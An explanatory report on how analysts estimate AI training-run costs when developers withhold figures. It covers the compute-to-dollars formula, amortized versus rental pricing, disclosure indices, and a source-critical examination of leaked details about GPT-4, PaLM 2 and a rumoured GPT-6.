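# Estimating AI training costs when developers withhold compute, hardware and spending figures

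## What must be known to price a training run, and what do developers withhold?

The training cost of an AI model is what its developer spends on the computing that turns an untrained network into a working model. A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, thousands of specialized chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the parameters to improve the model's text predictions. The model takes in text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The chips are expensive to buy or rent, and training the largest models costs tens of millions of dollars or far more.

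Most developers of leading models do not publish what their training runs cost, and they withhold most of the technical details an outsider would need to work it out. The training costs cited in news stories and policy papers are therefore mostly estimates, which analysts piece together from leaks, executives' remarks, test scores and financial documents. When none of these sources helps, analysts assume that the run resembled others of its time.

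"Training cost" can mean the cost of the final training run, which produced the released model, or the cost of developing the model as a whole. Development cost also includes earlier experiments, failed attempts and smaller trial models, the fine-tuning that later shapes the model's behavior, evaluation and, in some accounts, research staff pay. The calculation below covers only the final training run.

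### From parameters to dollars

The standard calculation has three steps:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

Cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI, a research organization that maintains a large database of AI models, explains in its documentation that running a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. A token that the model sees twice counts twice. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, only the active parameters count.

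The second step converts the number of calculations in the run into chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour, or 3,600 seconds. Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for data from other chips, so utilization is around 30 to 50% for large runs, according to Epoch AI.

This example of the full calculation uses invented numbers. A developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens. The run requires 6 × 200 billion × 12 trillion = 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the run achieves 40% of it, so one chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. The run takes 10 million chip-hours and, at $2 per chip-hour, costs $20 million. A cluster of 20,000 chips would finish in 500 hours, or about three weeks.

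Because the calculation only multiplies and divides, an error in any input carries through to the answer. At 30% utilization the same run costs about $27 million, and at 50% it costs $16 million. Confusing total with active parameters causes a larger error. If the invented model has a trillion total parameters, an analyst who knows only that number and uses it in the formula gets $100 million.

An analyst who knows how many chips ran, and for how long, can skip the first two steps. OpenAI wrote that training iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. That is about 60,000 chip-hours, so only the price per chip-hour is missing. Epoch AI estimates compute from the same figure by multiplying 2,500 chip-days by a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 30%, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. For its database, Epoch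 AI prefers to calculate compute from the model's size and data where it can, because converting hardware time to FLOP usually requires guessing the utilization. For cost, analysts ought to prefer chip-hours, which they can multiply directly by a price, because an estimate from parameters and tokens requires guessing the utilization.

### Why one model has several correct costs

The price per chip-hour depends on what the analyst wants to know. Rental-price cost uses a cloud provider's hourly price. Amortized cost counts the part of the hardware's purchase value that the run uses up, usually plus electricity. Hardware purchase cost is the price of the whole cluster, which retains most of its value when the run ends.

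The formula for amortized cost in common use comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, a study from Epoch AI and Stanford. They assume that a chip loses value at the rate at which newer chips offer more computing per dollar. In simplified form:

Amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A chip loses roughly 0.32 of its value in a year, which has 8,760 hours. Suppose the 20,000 chips in the invented example are new and cost $30,000 each, including their share of servers and networking. The amortized cost is then about $11 million before electricity, while the rental-price cost is still $20 million and buying the cluster costs $600 million. All three figures correctly describe the same three weeks of computing.

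For real models, Cottier and colleagues found that rental-price costs were about twice amortized costs on average, and that purchase costs were ten to a hundred times higher. They recommend the amortized figure for the largest models because their developers mostly own their chips or rent them privately for less than the public price. The purchase figure is more useful for judging who can afford to enter the business.

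Scope matters as much as the price basis. For GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimate $40 million for the final training run, amortized and with energy. Amortized hardware for the whole of development comes to $90 million, and the chips cost $800 million to acquire. Staff pay would come on top of the $90 million. Across the four models for which the study estimated it, staff accounted for 29 to 49% of development cost when company shares count as pay. (OpenAI has confirmed none of the inputs, and the compute figure for GPT-4 rests on secondhand reports.)

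Cottier and colleagues put the total computing used to develop a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. The evidence behind that range is thin and fairly old. The smaller versions of GPT-3 in OpenAI's 2020 paper alone add about 14% to the computing of the main run. Meta's team put the total for OPT-175B, an early open copy of GPT-3, at roughly twice that of the largest run. For BLOOM, a model from an international research collaboration, about 63% of the computing went to smaller models.

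The ratio may well be higher at today's leading companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* cites an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. That estimate covers the whole company, including work that fed into no particular model, so it does not give a multiplier for any one run. It suggests, however, that company spending is a poor stand-in for the cost of a run.

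Two developers have published their own cost breakdowns, which differ widely. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes IBM's estimate that its small Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, with $4 million spent on processing data, $2 million on searching for good training settings, $2 million on the final pre-training run and $2 million on later training and its experiments. The final pre-training run, which is what most people mean when they ask about training cost, was therefore a fifth of the total. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, reported $7 to 8 million for its model, of which about $6 million was computing and $1.5 million was research and development. Both models are far smaller than the largest ones, and it would be rash to assume that either split applies to those.

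Even what counts as the final run is somewhat unclear, because training now happens in several stages. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report of a small language model, calculates compute with the formula above and labels the result "an estimate, not a measured total". The figure for its own model includes pre-training and two later stages but leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. For the other models in the same chart, the stages included depend on what their developers published.

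### What developers disclose

OpenAI used to publish enough for outsiders to estimate what a training run cost. Its paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and its training data. But in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or design, the chips and computing that went into it, or how the company had assembled the data and carried out the training. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Jeremy Kahn that the reason was primarily that "it is simply a competitive environment" (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says...*, *Fortune*). He said safety would matter more as models became more capable.

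OpenAI's GPT-4 report includes charts that plot performance against training compute. Readers could normally get the compute figure from such charts, but OpenAI scaled the axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1, so they show only relative amounts.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report left out the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, the chip type, the number of chips and the run time, so readers could not complete even the first step of a cost estimate. Much of the information analysts now use for GPT-4 comes from a later leak.

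The most systematic check on what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers on 100 yes-or-no questions. The December 2025 edition covers the flagship models of 13 companies as of about May 2025. On the nine questions about computing, Wan and colleagues gave no points to OpenAI (for its o3 model), Anthropic (Claude 4), Mistral and Midjourney, and one point each to Google (Gemini 2.5), xAI (Grok 3), Amazon and Alibaba. Nine companies disclosed who provides their computing, and only nine scored any points on these questions, so the single point must be for naming the provider. The provider's name helps an analyst choose a rental price but supplies none of the other inputs to a cost estimate.

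Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute of the final training run, and only they disclosed a cost. Wan and colleagues add that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most. This makes frontier costs especially hard to estimate, because the published figures are for small models and are of little use for estimating the cost of large ones.

The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the drop occurred because the researchers rewrote most of the questions and made several stricter. But some companies also became less transparent. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but not in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late with its documents for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

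An analyst may still have useful data on a developer with a low score. Meta got two points out of nine on computing, yet it publishes chip-hours and chip type for each Llama release, according to a review of companies' emissions disclosures in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026). Those two facts are nearly all a cost estimate needs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek got four points, including those for its hardware and the length of the final run.

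Whether a 2026 model has a training compute figure depends on whether its developer lets others download it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled records for 62 selected systems up to August 2026, mainly from Epoch AI's data. All 35 downloadable ("open-weight") systems had a training compute figure. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had neither an official figure nor an outside estimate in the databases Costa used, and those 19 included every closed 2026 release in the sample. Costa chose the systems for another purpose and warns that they are not a census. Official documents are little help. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes the documentation of the GPT-5 series as a scattered mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages.

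Downloadable models are easier to price because anyone can count their parameters, and their developers usually disclose the amount of training data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 such releases and found that 37 disclosed data size. Only two met the standard for disclosing the final run's compute, and only two met the standard for disclosing its duration. These standards are strict, and some of the other reports gave chip-hours or a compute budget but explained them too little to qualify. For a typical open model, then, the first step of the chain can be done, but the second needs assumptions about the chip and its utilization. Developers of less prominent models disclose less. Among models with at least 5,000 downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found that 3.4% stated training hours and 7.9% stated the number of devices.

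Developers may also stop disclosing information they released for earlier models. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases within model families and found ten cases in which a later release lost a point for disclosing computing details, and six in which it gained one. Even OLMo, a family known for publishing almost everything, lost its point for final-run compute between its second and third versions. When a figure is no longer reported, analysts usually substitute the one for the previous model. *Limite 1B* assumes that Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on the 36 trillion tokens it reported for Qwen3, but notes that claims about the wider model family imply larger budgets.

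European regulators can request information that developers do not have to publish. Article 53 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with exceptions for some open-source models, to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation includes the computing used for training and the training time. The authorities must not disclose confidential information. The only training information the companies must publish is a summary of the content they trained on, which does not cover chips or hours. Annex XI does not require a dollar figure, so a regulator with the documentation would still have to choose a price for the computing to estimate the cost.

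### Which evidence fills which gap

For a leading closed model, an outside analyst starts with almost none of the figures needed to calculate the training cost and has to get them from other sources. Each kind of evidence helps with a different step in the calculation, and some evidence provides a dollar figure directly.

| Kind of evidence | Link it supplies | What the analyst still needs |
|---|---|---|
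| Leaked technical details | Parameters, tokens, number of chips, run time | A price per chip-hour, and some way to check the leak |
| Executives' remarks | A dollar total, or a lower or upper bound on it | The scope (final run or development) and the price basis |
| Benchmark scores | FLOP | Chip type, utilization and price |
| Investor documents and company accounts | A company's total spending over a period | The share that went to one run of one model |
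| Default assumptions | Whatever is left, often utilization, chip type or price | Evidence that this run was a typical one |

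## How much can leaked technical details establish?

A good leak can replace most of the cost calculation. The best-known leak about a closed model, GPT-4, included the number of chips and how long they ran, so a cost estimate needs only a price per chip-hour. It also included the parameter and token counts, which can be used to check the estimate.

### How GPT-4's details came out

On March 24, 2023, within days of GPT-4's release, the news site Semafor reported that the model had 1 trillion parameters. Semafor had spoken to eight people familiar with OpenAI's history. *GPT-4* (Thompson, 2023), a running log of facts and rumors about the model, records that figure and many of the later claims.

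In June, the engineer and entrepreneur George Hotz gave a different account in *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, a Latent Space podcast interview. He described GPT-4 as "an eight-way mixture model" with 220 billion parameters in each part, or 1.76 trillion in all. He added that it does "16 inferences", without explaining what he meant. Hotz said he had "some rough numbers on the weights" but knew less about how OpenAI had trained the model. The hosts asked listeners not to obsess over the GPT-4 discussion because it was "mostly rumor".

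Some people in the field found the leaked GPT-4 details believable. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI software library PyTorch, wrote on Twitter that he "might have heard the same", according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). He guessed that people passed such information around but did not want to say it out loud.

The research newsletter SemiAnalysis published the detailed figures on July 10 in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered the information "from many sources" but named none of them. Only paying subscribers could read the technical details. In the free section, Patel and Wong claimed only that the model was "larger than 1 trillion parameters". By the next day, a summary of the subscriber-only section was on Twitter and on Pastebin,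 a site for sharing plain text. Its author later deleted the Twitter version, but Thompson kept a copy.

According to that summary, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, plus about 55 billion parameters shared by all tokens. Each token passes through two experts, so about 280 billion parameters are active at a time. OpenAI trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens, counting repeated passes (two over ordinary text and four over code). The run took 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at 32 to 36% utilization and used 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. The summary's cost estimate of about $63 million assumes that an A100 cost about $1 an hour in the cloud.

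Whoever wrote the text that spread mixed personal guesses with material from the SemiAnalysis report. One passage, which begins "My own opinion", suggests that OpenAI built a dataset of college textbooks by hand. The text also contains hedges such as "We believe" and "not sure 100%", and readers can't always tell whether these come from its writer or from SemiAnalysis.

### Do the figures fit together?

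An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Running 25,000 of them for 90 days at 32% utilization gives 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and running them for 100 days at 36% gives 2.4 × 10^25. The leaked total of 2.15 × 10^25 falls between the two.

The model's size and data imply 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion = 2.18 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within 2% of the leaked total. A minor detail about batches is also consistent. Batches are the groups of tokens that the model processes between adjustments. The summary lists batches of 60 million tokens late in the run and 7.5 million per expert, which is correct if each token visits two of the 16 experts.

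The $63 million figure fits less well. Running 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days takes 54 to 60 million chip-hours, which costs $54 million to $60 million at $1 an hour. A cost of $63 million would require a 105-day run or a price of $1.05 to $1.17 per chip-hour. Rounding could explain the gap, since the summary has "about" in front of nearly every number.

The assumed price matters more than the missing few million, because nobody leaked what OpenAI paid for its computing. The $63 million is a calculation that assumes a price of a dollar an hour. Patel and Wong showed little interest in the figure, calling training costs "irrelevant" for companies of this size and arguing that serving the model to users costs far more. As the story spread, The Decoder reported that training had cost around $63 million and left out the assumed price.

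The close agreement among the technical figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them may have been calculated from the others.

| Leaked figure | Value | Could someone calculate it from the other figures? |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | About 1.8 trillion | Yes: 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion |
| Active parameters | About 280 billion | Yes: 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion |
| Training tokens | About 13 trillion | Only by working back from the compute |
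| Training compute | 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes: 6 × active parameters × tokens |
| Chips | About 25,000 A100s | Only by assuming a utilization |
| Run time | 90 to 100 days | Only by assuming a utilization |
| Utilization | 32 to 36% | Yes: compute ÷ what the chips could do at peak speed |
| Cost | About $63 million | Roughly: chip-hours × $1 |

Utilization is the most suspicious entry because someone could have derived it from the model's size, its data, the number of chips and the run time. Dividing 2.18 × 10^25 FLOP by what 25,000 A100s can do at peak speed gives 36% for a 90-day run and 32% for a 100-day run. Those are exactly the two ends of the leaked range, so the range probably came from this calculation and not from OpenAI. If so, multiplying utilization back by chips and days has to return the right compute, and the agreement shows only that the arithmetic is correct.

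(The arithmetic is not perfect everywhere. The summary has GPT-4 using 560 trillion operations to produce one token. Two operations for each of 280 billion parameters is 560 billion, so the figure is a thousand times too high. This does not affect the training figures.)

The leaked figures pass one test that they could have failed. The number of chips, run time, model size and amount of data together imply a utilization that is realistic for a large run. If they had implied 3% or 150%, at least one of them would have to be wrong. But many false figures would pass as well. With 20,000 chips instead of 25,000, the implied utilization would be 41 to 45%, which looks just as reasonable, and the cost would be a fifth lower. An expert who heard some of the figures and estimated the rest would also produce a consistent set, without intending to deceive anyone.

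### Confirmation or repetition?

Better evidence would come from someone who learned the figures independently. The Decoder wrote that the SemiAnalysis report confirmed most of what people like Hotz had already shared. The two accounts do nearly agree on total size, with 1.76 trillion parameters from Hotz and 1.8 trillion from SemiAnalysis, but they differ on the design. Hotz described eight parts of 220 billion parameters each, while SemiAnalysis described 16 experts of 111 billion each.

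Hotz's and SemiAnalysis's accounts may be two versions of one story. SemiAnalysis's 16 experts of 111 billion parameters each can be grouped into eight pairs of 222 billion, which is close to Hotz's description, and Hotz also mentioned the number 16 without explaining it. If he had heard a garbled description of the design that SemiAnalysis later published, both accounts could easily have come from the same people. Chintala's comment suggests that the information was circulating among AI researchers, but it doesn't show how many insiders it came from. Semafor's figure of 1 trillion parameters conflicts with both accounts, and Semafor is the only one of the three to say how many sources it had.

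One of the podcast's hosts also put GPT-4's training at "100 person years", using Hotz's unit, in which one "person" of computing is 64 A100s. Running 64 A100s for 100 years takes 56 million chip-hours, which is within the 54 to 60 million implied by the SemiAnalysis figures. The interview came out about three weeks before the SemiAnalysis report, which suggests that some estimate of the run's size was already circulating in June. This is weak evidence, though, because the host gave no source and 100 is a very round number. He may also have meant the operations the chips actually performed rather than chip time, in which case the total would be 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the leaked figure.

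Later articles mostly repeat the leak. HackerNoon's *The Next Era of AI* lists the leaked numbers under the heading "Model Stats", as if they came from a data sheet. The original summary gives a cost of $63 million for training on A100s at $1 an hour, and $21.5 million for repeating the run on newer H100 chips at $2 an hour. Inspire2Rise swaps the two, saying that H100s would have cost $63 million and that OpenAI chose A100s to bring the cost down to $21.5 million. Thompson's one-line digest of the leak describes "15x 120B parameter experts", but the full text right below it gives 16 experts, 120 layers, and 15 stages into which OpenAI divided the model during training. 15 times 120 billion happens to equal 1.8 trillion. Mistakes like these can help an analyst trace copying, because two pages with the same mistake probably share a source.

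At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2024, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the company, which makes the A100, described GPT-4 as having about 1.8 trillion parameters and needing several trillion tokens of training data, AIwire (2024) reported. ETCentric's *GTC* does not name the 1.8-trillion-parameter model and presents it as an example in a sales comparison. Training it would take 8,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation and 15 megawatts of power, or 2,000 of the new Blackwell chips and 4 megawatts. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* quotes Huang as saying that a model with trillions of parameters would need "30 billion quadrillion floating point operations", which is 3 × 10^25, or about 40% more than the leaked total for GPT-4.

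Huang could have been an independent source, because OpenAI trains on Nvidia's chips and a supplier may well know what a large customer did with them. But the leak was eight months old by then and well known in the industry, and he does not explain in these reports where his number came from. His figure of 8,000 Hopper chips also resembles the leaked summary's estimate that about 8,192 H100s (the main Hopper chip) could repeat the run in 55 days. This may be a coincidence, because 8,192 is a power of two and a natural size for a cluster.

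Huang's compute figure does not look copied, since it is 3 × 10^25 FLOP rather than 2.15 × 10^25, but it may not describe the real run. With all 1.8 trillion parameters in the formula, 3 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to 2.8 trillion tokens, which fits "several trillion". With only the 280 billion active parameters, it corresponds to 18 trillion. Perhaps someone at Nvidia did a quick calculation for the keynote and assumed GPT-4 uses all its parameters for every token. Huang's remarks give moderate support for the parameter total and weak support for anything that determines the cost.

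The total number of parameters is the best-supported figure but the least useful for estimating cost, because training compute depends on the number of active parameters. The chip count and run time matter most, but they rest much more heavily on the SemiAnalysis report. OpenAI has said that training ended in August 2022 but not when it began, so official information doesn't establish whether the run took 90, 100 or 150 days.

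The model's size and training data provide a partial check on the leaked chip count. If the model had 280 billion active parameters and trained on 13 trillion tokens, and the A100s ran at 30 to 50% utilization, the run took 39 to 65 million chip-hours. The total implied by the leak falls toward the upper end of that range. But the parameter and token counts come from the same leak, and Epoch AI marks its record for GPT-4 as Speculative.

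### From 25,000 chips to $40 million

Applying Cottier and colleagues' amortized method to the leaked chip count and run time gives a cost very close to their $40 million figure for the final run.

The method begins with what the hardware cost to buy. An A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020. Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of a single A100 by 1.66 to include the rest of the server and by 1.23 to include the network that connects the servers:

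$15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $30,600 per chip

For 25,000 chips this comes to about $770 million, which fits their published figure of $800 million for the purchase.

The next step is to estimate how much value the chips lost before training began. Cottier and colleagues assume that buyers received a new type of chip 90 days after its release, so they would have received the A100 in August 2020. If the run ended in August 2022 after about 95 days, it started in May 2022, about 1.7 years after that delivery date. At Cottier and colleagues' rate of depreciation, each chip had kept 57% of its value by then, or about $17,500.

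The run itself used up some of what remained. At 95 days, 25,000 chips run for 57 million chip-hours:

$17,500 × (57 million ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 ≈ $36 million

Electricity adds little to the cost. Cottier and colleagues assume that servers with Nvidia chips draw 75% of their rated power on average, and that a large company's data center needs another 10% for cooling and power distribution. If each chip and its share of the server are together rated at 0.8 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the run's electricity cost about $3 million. That brings the total to just under $40 million, or about 70 cents per chip-hour.

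The $63 million and $40 million estimates appear to be based on the same leaked hardware figures at two different prices, so neither confirms the other. If the leak overstated the number of chips by half, both estimates would be too high by the same proportion.

The $40 million also depends on an assumption about the age of the chips. The method counts depreciation from the date when A100s first reached buyers, not from the date when anyone installed OpenAI's. If the chips were new in May 2022 and cost the same as in 2020, the hardware cost of the run would be $64 million before electricity. (This is close to the leaked $63 million only by accident.)

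Neither figure covers everything that went into GPT-4. According to the leaked summary, OpenAI later fine-tuned the model on about 2 trillion more tokens to add vision. If that stage used all the active parameters, it would add roughly 16% to the training compute. Both figures are also well below Sam Altman's "more than $100 million", which may have covered more than the final run.

### A leak without chips: PaLM 2

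In May 2023, about a week after Google announced its language model PaLM 2, CNBC reported details that Google had withheld. According to Computing's summary of the story, *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors*, PaLM 2 was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, compared with 780 billion for its predecessor, PaLM. Computing also gives PaLM 2's size as 340 billion parameters, down from PaLM's 540 billion.

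These two numbers are enough to estimate the compute, provided that the model uses all its parameters for every token:

6 × 340 billion × 3.6 trillion = 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The same formula gives 2.5 × 10^24 for PaLM. PaLM 2 was more than a third smaller but needed almost three times as much computing to train. An analyst who knew only the parameter counts would probably have guessed that PaLM 2 cost less.

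Google's statements partly support the leak. Google describes PaLM 2 as smaller than PaLM and credits "compute-optimal scaling", which means increasing a model's size and its training data in proportion to each other. The leaked figures show a shift toward data, from 1.4 tokens per parameter in PaLM to nearly 11 in PaLM 2. But many other combinations of model size and training data would also fit Google's general description.

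The leak did not include the number of chips or the length of the run. Google had disclosed at the launch that it built PaLM 2 on its TPU v4 chips, according to TechCrunch. A TPU v4 has a peak speed of about 275 trillion FLOP per second, so at 30 to 50% utilization the run would have taken about 15 to 25 million chip-hours.

It is much harder to estimate what those chip-hours cost Google, because Google does not sell TPUs. Cottier and colleagues estimated that one TPU v4 costs the company about $2,200 based on manufacturing costs, or about $12,100 based on the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. For PaLM 2, the range in chip price is wider than the range in chip-hours. Even if CNBC's numbers are exactly right, the estimated dollar cost could be several times too high or too low.

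### A leak about GPT-6

Leaks about newer models can contain much less. 新智元's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), published by a Chinese AI news outlet in August 2026, reports in its headline a rumor that GPT-6 has 10 trillion parameters. The article relies on an X account called ChrisGPT, which said that OpenAI would release its model Astra as GPT-6 that month. It also mentions unnamed people who said in July that OpenAI's next model would have around 10 trillion parameters. The financial site Wallstreetcn carried the same article the same morning, but this didn't add another source for the rumor.

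The name turned out to be right. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was setting a record on a difficult mathematics benchmark by September. That lends the account some credibility about OpenAI's release plans. But someone can know a product's name without knowing anything about its design, and the parameter count remains unconfirmed.

Even if the figure of 10 trillion parameters is correct, it is little help in estimating cost. In the GPT-4 leak, about 16% of the parameters were active. The same share of 10 trillion would be 1.6 trillion. If only 3% were active, that would be 300 billion, and training on the same number of tokens would take about a fifth of the compute. The article doesn't give GPT-6's active parameters, training tokens, number of chips or run time. On training hardware, it includes only a commentator's opinion that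 OpenAI had probably trained a different model, code-named Doug, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

The article also shows signs of careless copying. In a comparison of model sizes, it describes an earlier OpenAI model, code-named Spud, as having about "4T token", where the writer probably meant parameters. An analyst who entered 4 trillion in the formula as the amount of training data would get a meaningless result. The article also shows how much larger GPT-6 would be by comparing it with GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure from an older leak that OpenAI never confirmed.

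### How to judge a leak

An analyst should first ask who saw the information, in what form, and how many people passed it on. A document from inside the company, or an account from someone who worked on the training run, is better evidence than a report that cites "many sources". The most widely seen version of GPT-4's chip count is an anonymous summary of an article whose own sources are anonymous. Finding the earliest version of any leak helps, because later versions tend to omit conditions such as "if their cost in the cloud was about $1".

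Specific figures are more useful than vague ones only when they bear on the cost. The most valuable are the chip type, the number of chips and the run time. The leaked claim that GPT-4 has 120 layers in 15 stages is specific, and the numbers divide evenly, but neither number affects the price of the run. An expert could also invent such details more easily than a layperson could.

Before checking whether leaked figures are consistent, the analyst should set aside any that someone could have calculated from the rest, as the GPT-4 utilization probably was. If the remaining figures imply something impossible, the leak is wrong. A plausible result is only weak evidence that the leak is right, because false figures can easily produce one too.

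Independent support for a leaked figure has to come from someone with separate access to the facts, so a hundred articles repeating the figure of 25,000 A100s don't count. Ideally, the support also concerns a different quantity, such as a cluster's power supply, a supplier's deliveries or a company's leaked finances. Google's statement that PaLM 2 was smaller than PaLM is a modest example of independent support.

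A source's motives suggest which way its figure might be wrong. SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions, and its reputation depends on being right, but a report with a number for everything is easier to sell than one with gaps. Hotz was promoting a $15,000 computer for running AI models at home, and he told the podcast that secretive companies are hiding "something that's not that cool". A GPT-4 that was little more than eight ordinary models joined together suited his argument. Huang was introducing a more powerful chip and told the audience, "We're going to need a bigger GPU", so a very large model suited his. The two had opposite reasons to distort the truth but gave nearly the same parameter count, which makes that count more believable, unless Huang was repeating what he had read.

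## What does a public remark about cost, such as "more than $100 million", tell us?

On April 13, 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman spoke at an MIT event, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. Kundu writes in *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that when someone asked Altman about speculation that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, he replied that it cost more than that and did not elaborate.

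The $100 million figure came from the question Altman was asked. He said only that the cost was higher, so the figure is a lower bound. He did not say how much higher, or which costs he had in mind. He might have given the same answer if asked about $50 million.

Five days after the remark, Fortune (2023) dropped the words "more than" and wrote that GPT-4's training "reportedly cost $100 million". A year later, Fortune (2024) was more careful, writing that Altman had "vaguely pegged" the cost at "more than" $100 million. The blog Astral Codex Ten also used a flat $100 million, in a series with GPT-2 at $40,000 and GPT-3 at $4 million. It assumed that each generation would cost about 30 times the last and arrived at $2 trillion for GPT-7. Such extrapolations depend heavily on what the $100 million means. From GPT-3's $4 million, costs grew tenfold if GPT-4 cost $40 million and 50-fold if it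 cost $200 million. Over three more generations, the difference between those growth rates changes the result by a factor of 125.

In a second version of the remark, reported in a 2025 Reuters story carried by CTV News, Altman said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. Reuters doesn't give the occasion, so this may be the MIT exchange in different words or a separate remark. "Foundational model training" could also cover more than one model.

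### Which readings make the remark true?

The estimates based on the GPT-4 leak, $40 million amortized and $63 million at a dollar per chip-hour, contradict Altman's remark only if he meant the cost of the final training run, priced in one of those two ways. The table compares his remark with other costs he could have meant, using estimates from Cottier and colleagues and from the leak.

| What "cost" might mean | Estimate for GPT-4 | More than $100 million? |
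|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortized | $40 million | No, unless the estimate is 2.5 times too low |
| Final run, rental price | $63 million to $80 million | No, but a higher hourly price would change that |
| All development computing, amortized | $90 million | Just short |
| All development computing, rental price | $140 million to $175 million | Yes |
| Development computing, amortized, plus staff | $140 million to $190 million | Yes |
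| Buying the chips | $800 million | Yes |

The $80 million figure is based on the average twofold gap that Cottier and colleagues found between rental-price and amortized costs. For rented development computing, the table multiplies both rental figures by 2.2, the study's median multiplier for development. The staff row uses hardware's share of development cost, which was 47 to 64% for the four models in the study. At those shares, $90 million of hardware implies a total of $140 million to $190 million. Excluding equity from staff pay lowers the total to between $120 million and $150 million, still above Altman's bound.

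Cottier and colleagues estimated the staff cost of GPT-4 from the 284 contributors OpenAI listed, assuming that a typical contributor spent 20% of their working time on the model and that median pay was $330,000 a year. Multiplying these figures gives about $19 million for each year of development, but the real cost could easily be half or twice that.

Even the first two rows don't rule out the narrow readings. For a model trained on GPUs, the study's 90% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the amortized estimate, so the interval for a $40 million estimate is $12 million to $160 million. The leaked 54 to 60 million chip-hours would pass $100 million at a rental price of about $1.75 each. Cottier and colleagues used the discounted prices that cloud providers offer for three-year commitments, because the quotes they requested were often well below list prices. List prices would give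 a higher total.

OpenAI probably thought of the cost as what it paid for computing. It trained on Microsoft's cloud, so the amortized figure is closer to Microsoft's cost than to OpenAI's. This favors the rental-price rows, and if Altman was also counting experiments, the total would easily be "more than $100 million". But this is a guess about what he had in mind, and neither his remark nor the leak disproves the other.

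### Where the development multiplier comes from

Whether development computing passes $100 million depends on the multiplier of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues apply to the final run. They built it from four pieces of evidence:

- **GPT-3.** Adding the smaller versions in OpenAI's paper gives a multiplier of only 1.14, which is a minimum because it leaves out failed runs and all other experiments.
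- **OPT-175B.** The study uses a multiplier of about 2, but the developers' wording was "roughly 2x higher" than the largest run, which read literally could mean 3.
- **BLOOM.** With 63% of the computing spent on smaller models, the multiplier is 2.7.
- **Meta's AI computing as a whole.** One published estimate has a unit of experimentation for every two units of training, a multiplier of 1.5. But "training" there includes retraining and some tuning, so the ratio to a single final run would be higher.

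The upper end of the range is an assumption, not a measurement. Cottier and colleagues thought it plausible that a developer would need several large experiments before the main run, "say, 4x". They calculated the median of 2.2 as the square root of 1.2 × 4, assuming a log-normal distribution.

None of this evidence comes from GPT-4 or any later commercial model. The OPT-175B team was following a known recipe and should have needed fewer experiments than a team designing something new, so its ratio may be too low for GPT-4. BLOOM's ratio may be too high because its developers also released the smaller models, so part of that 63% went to finished models rather than experiments.

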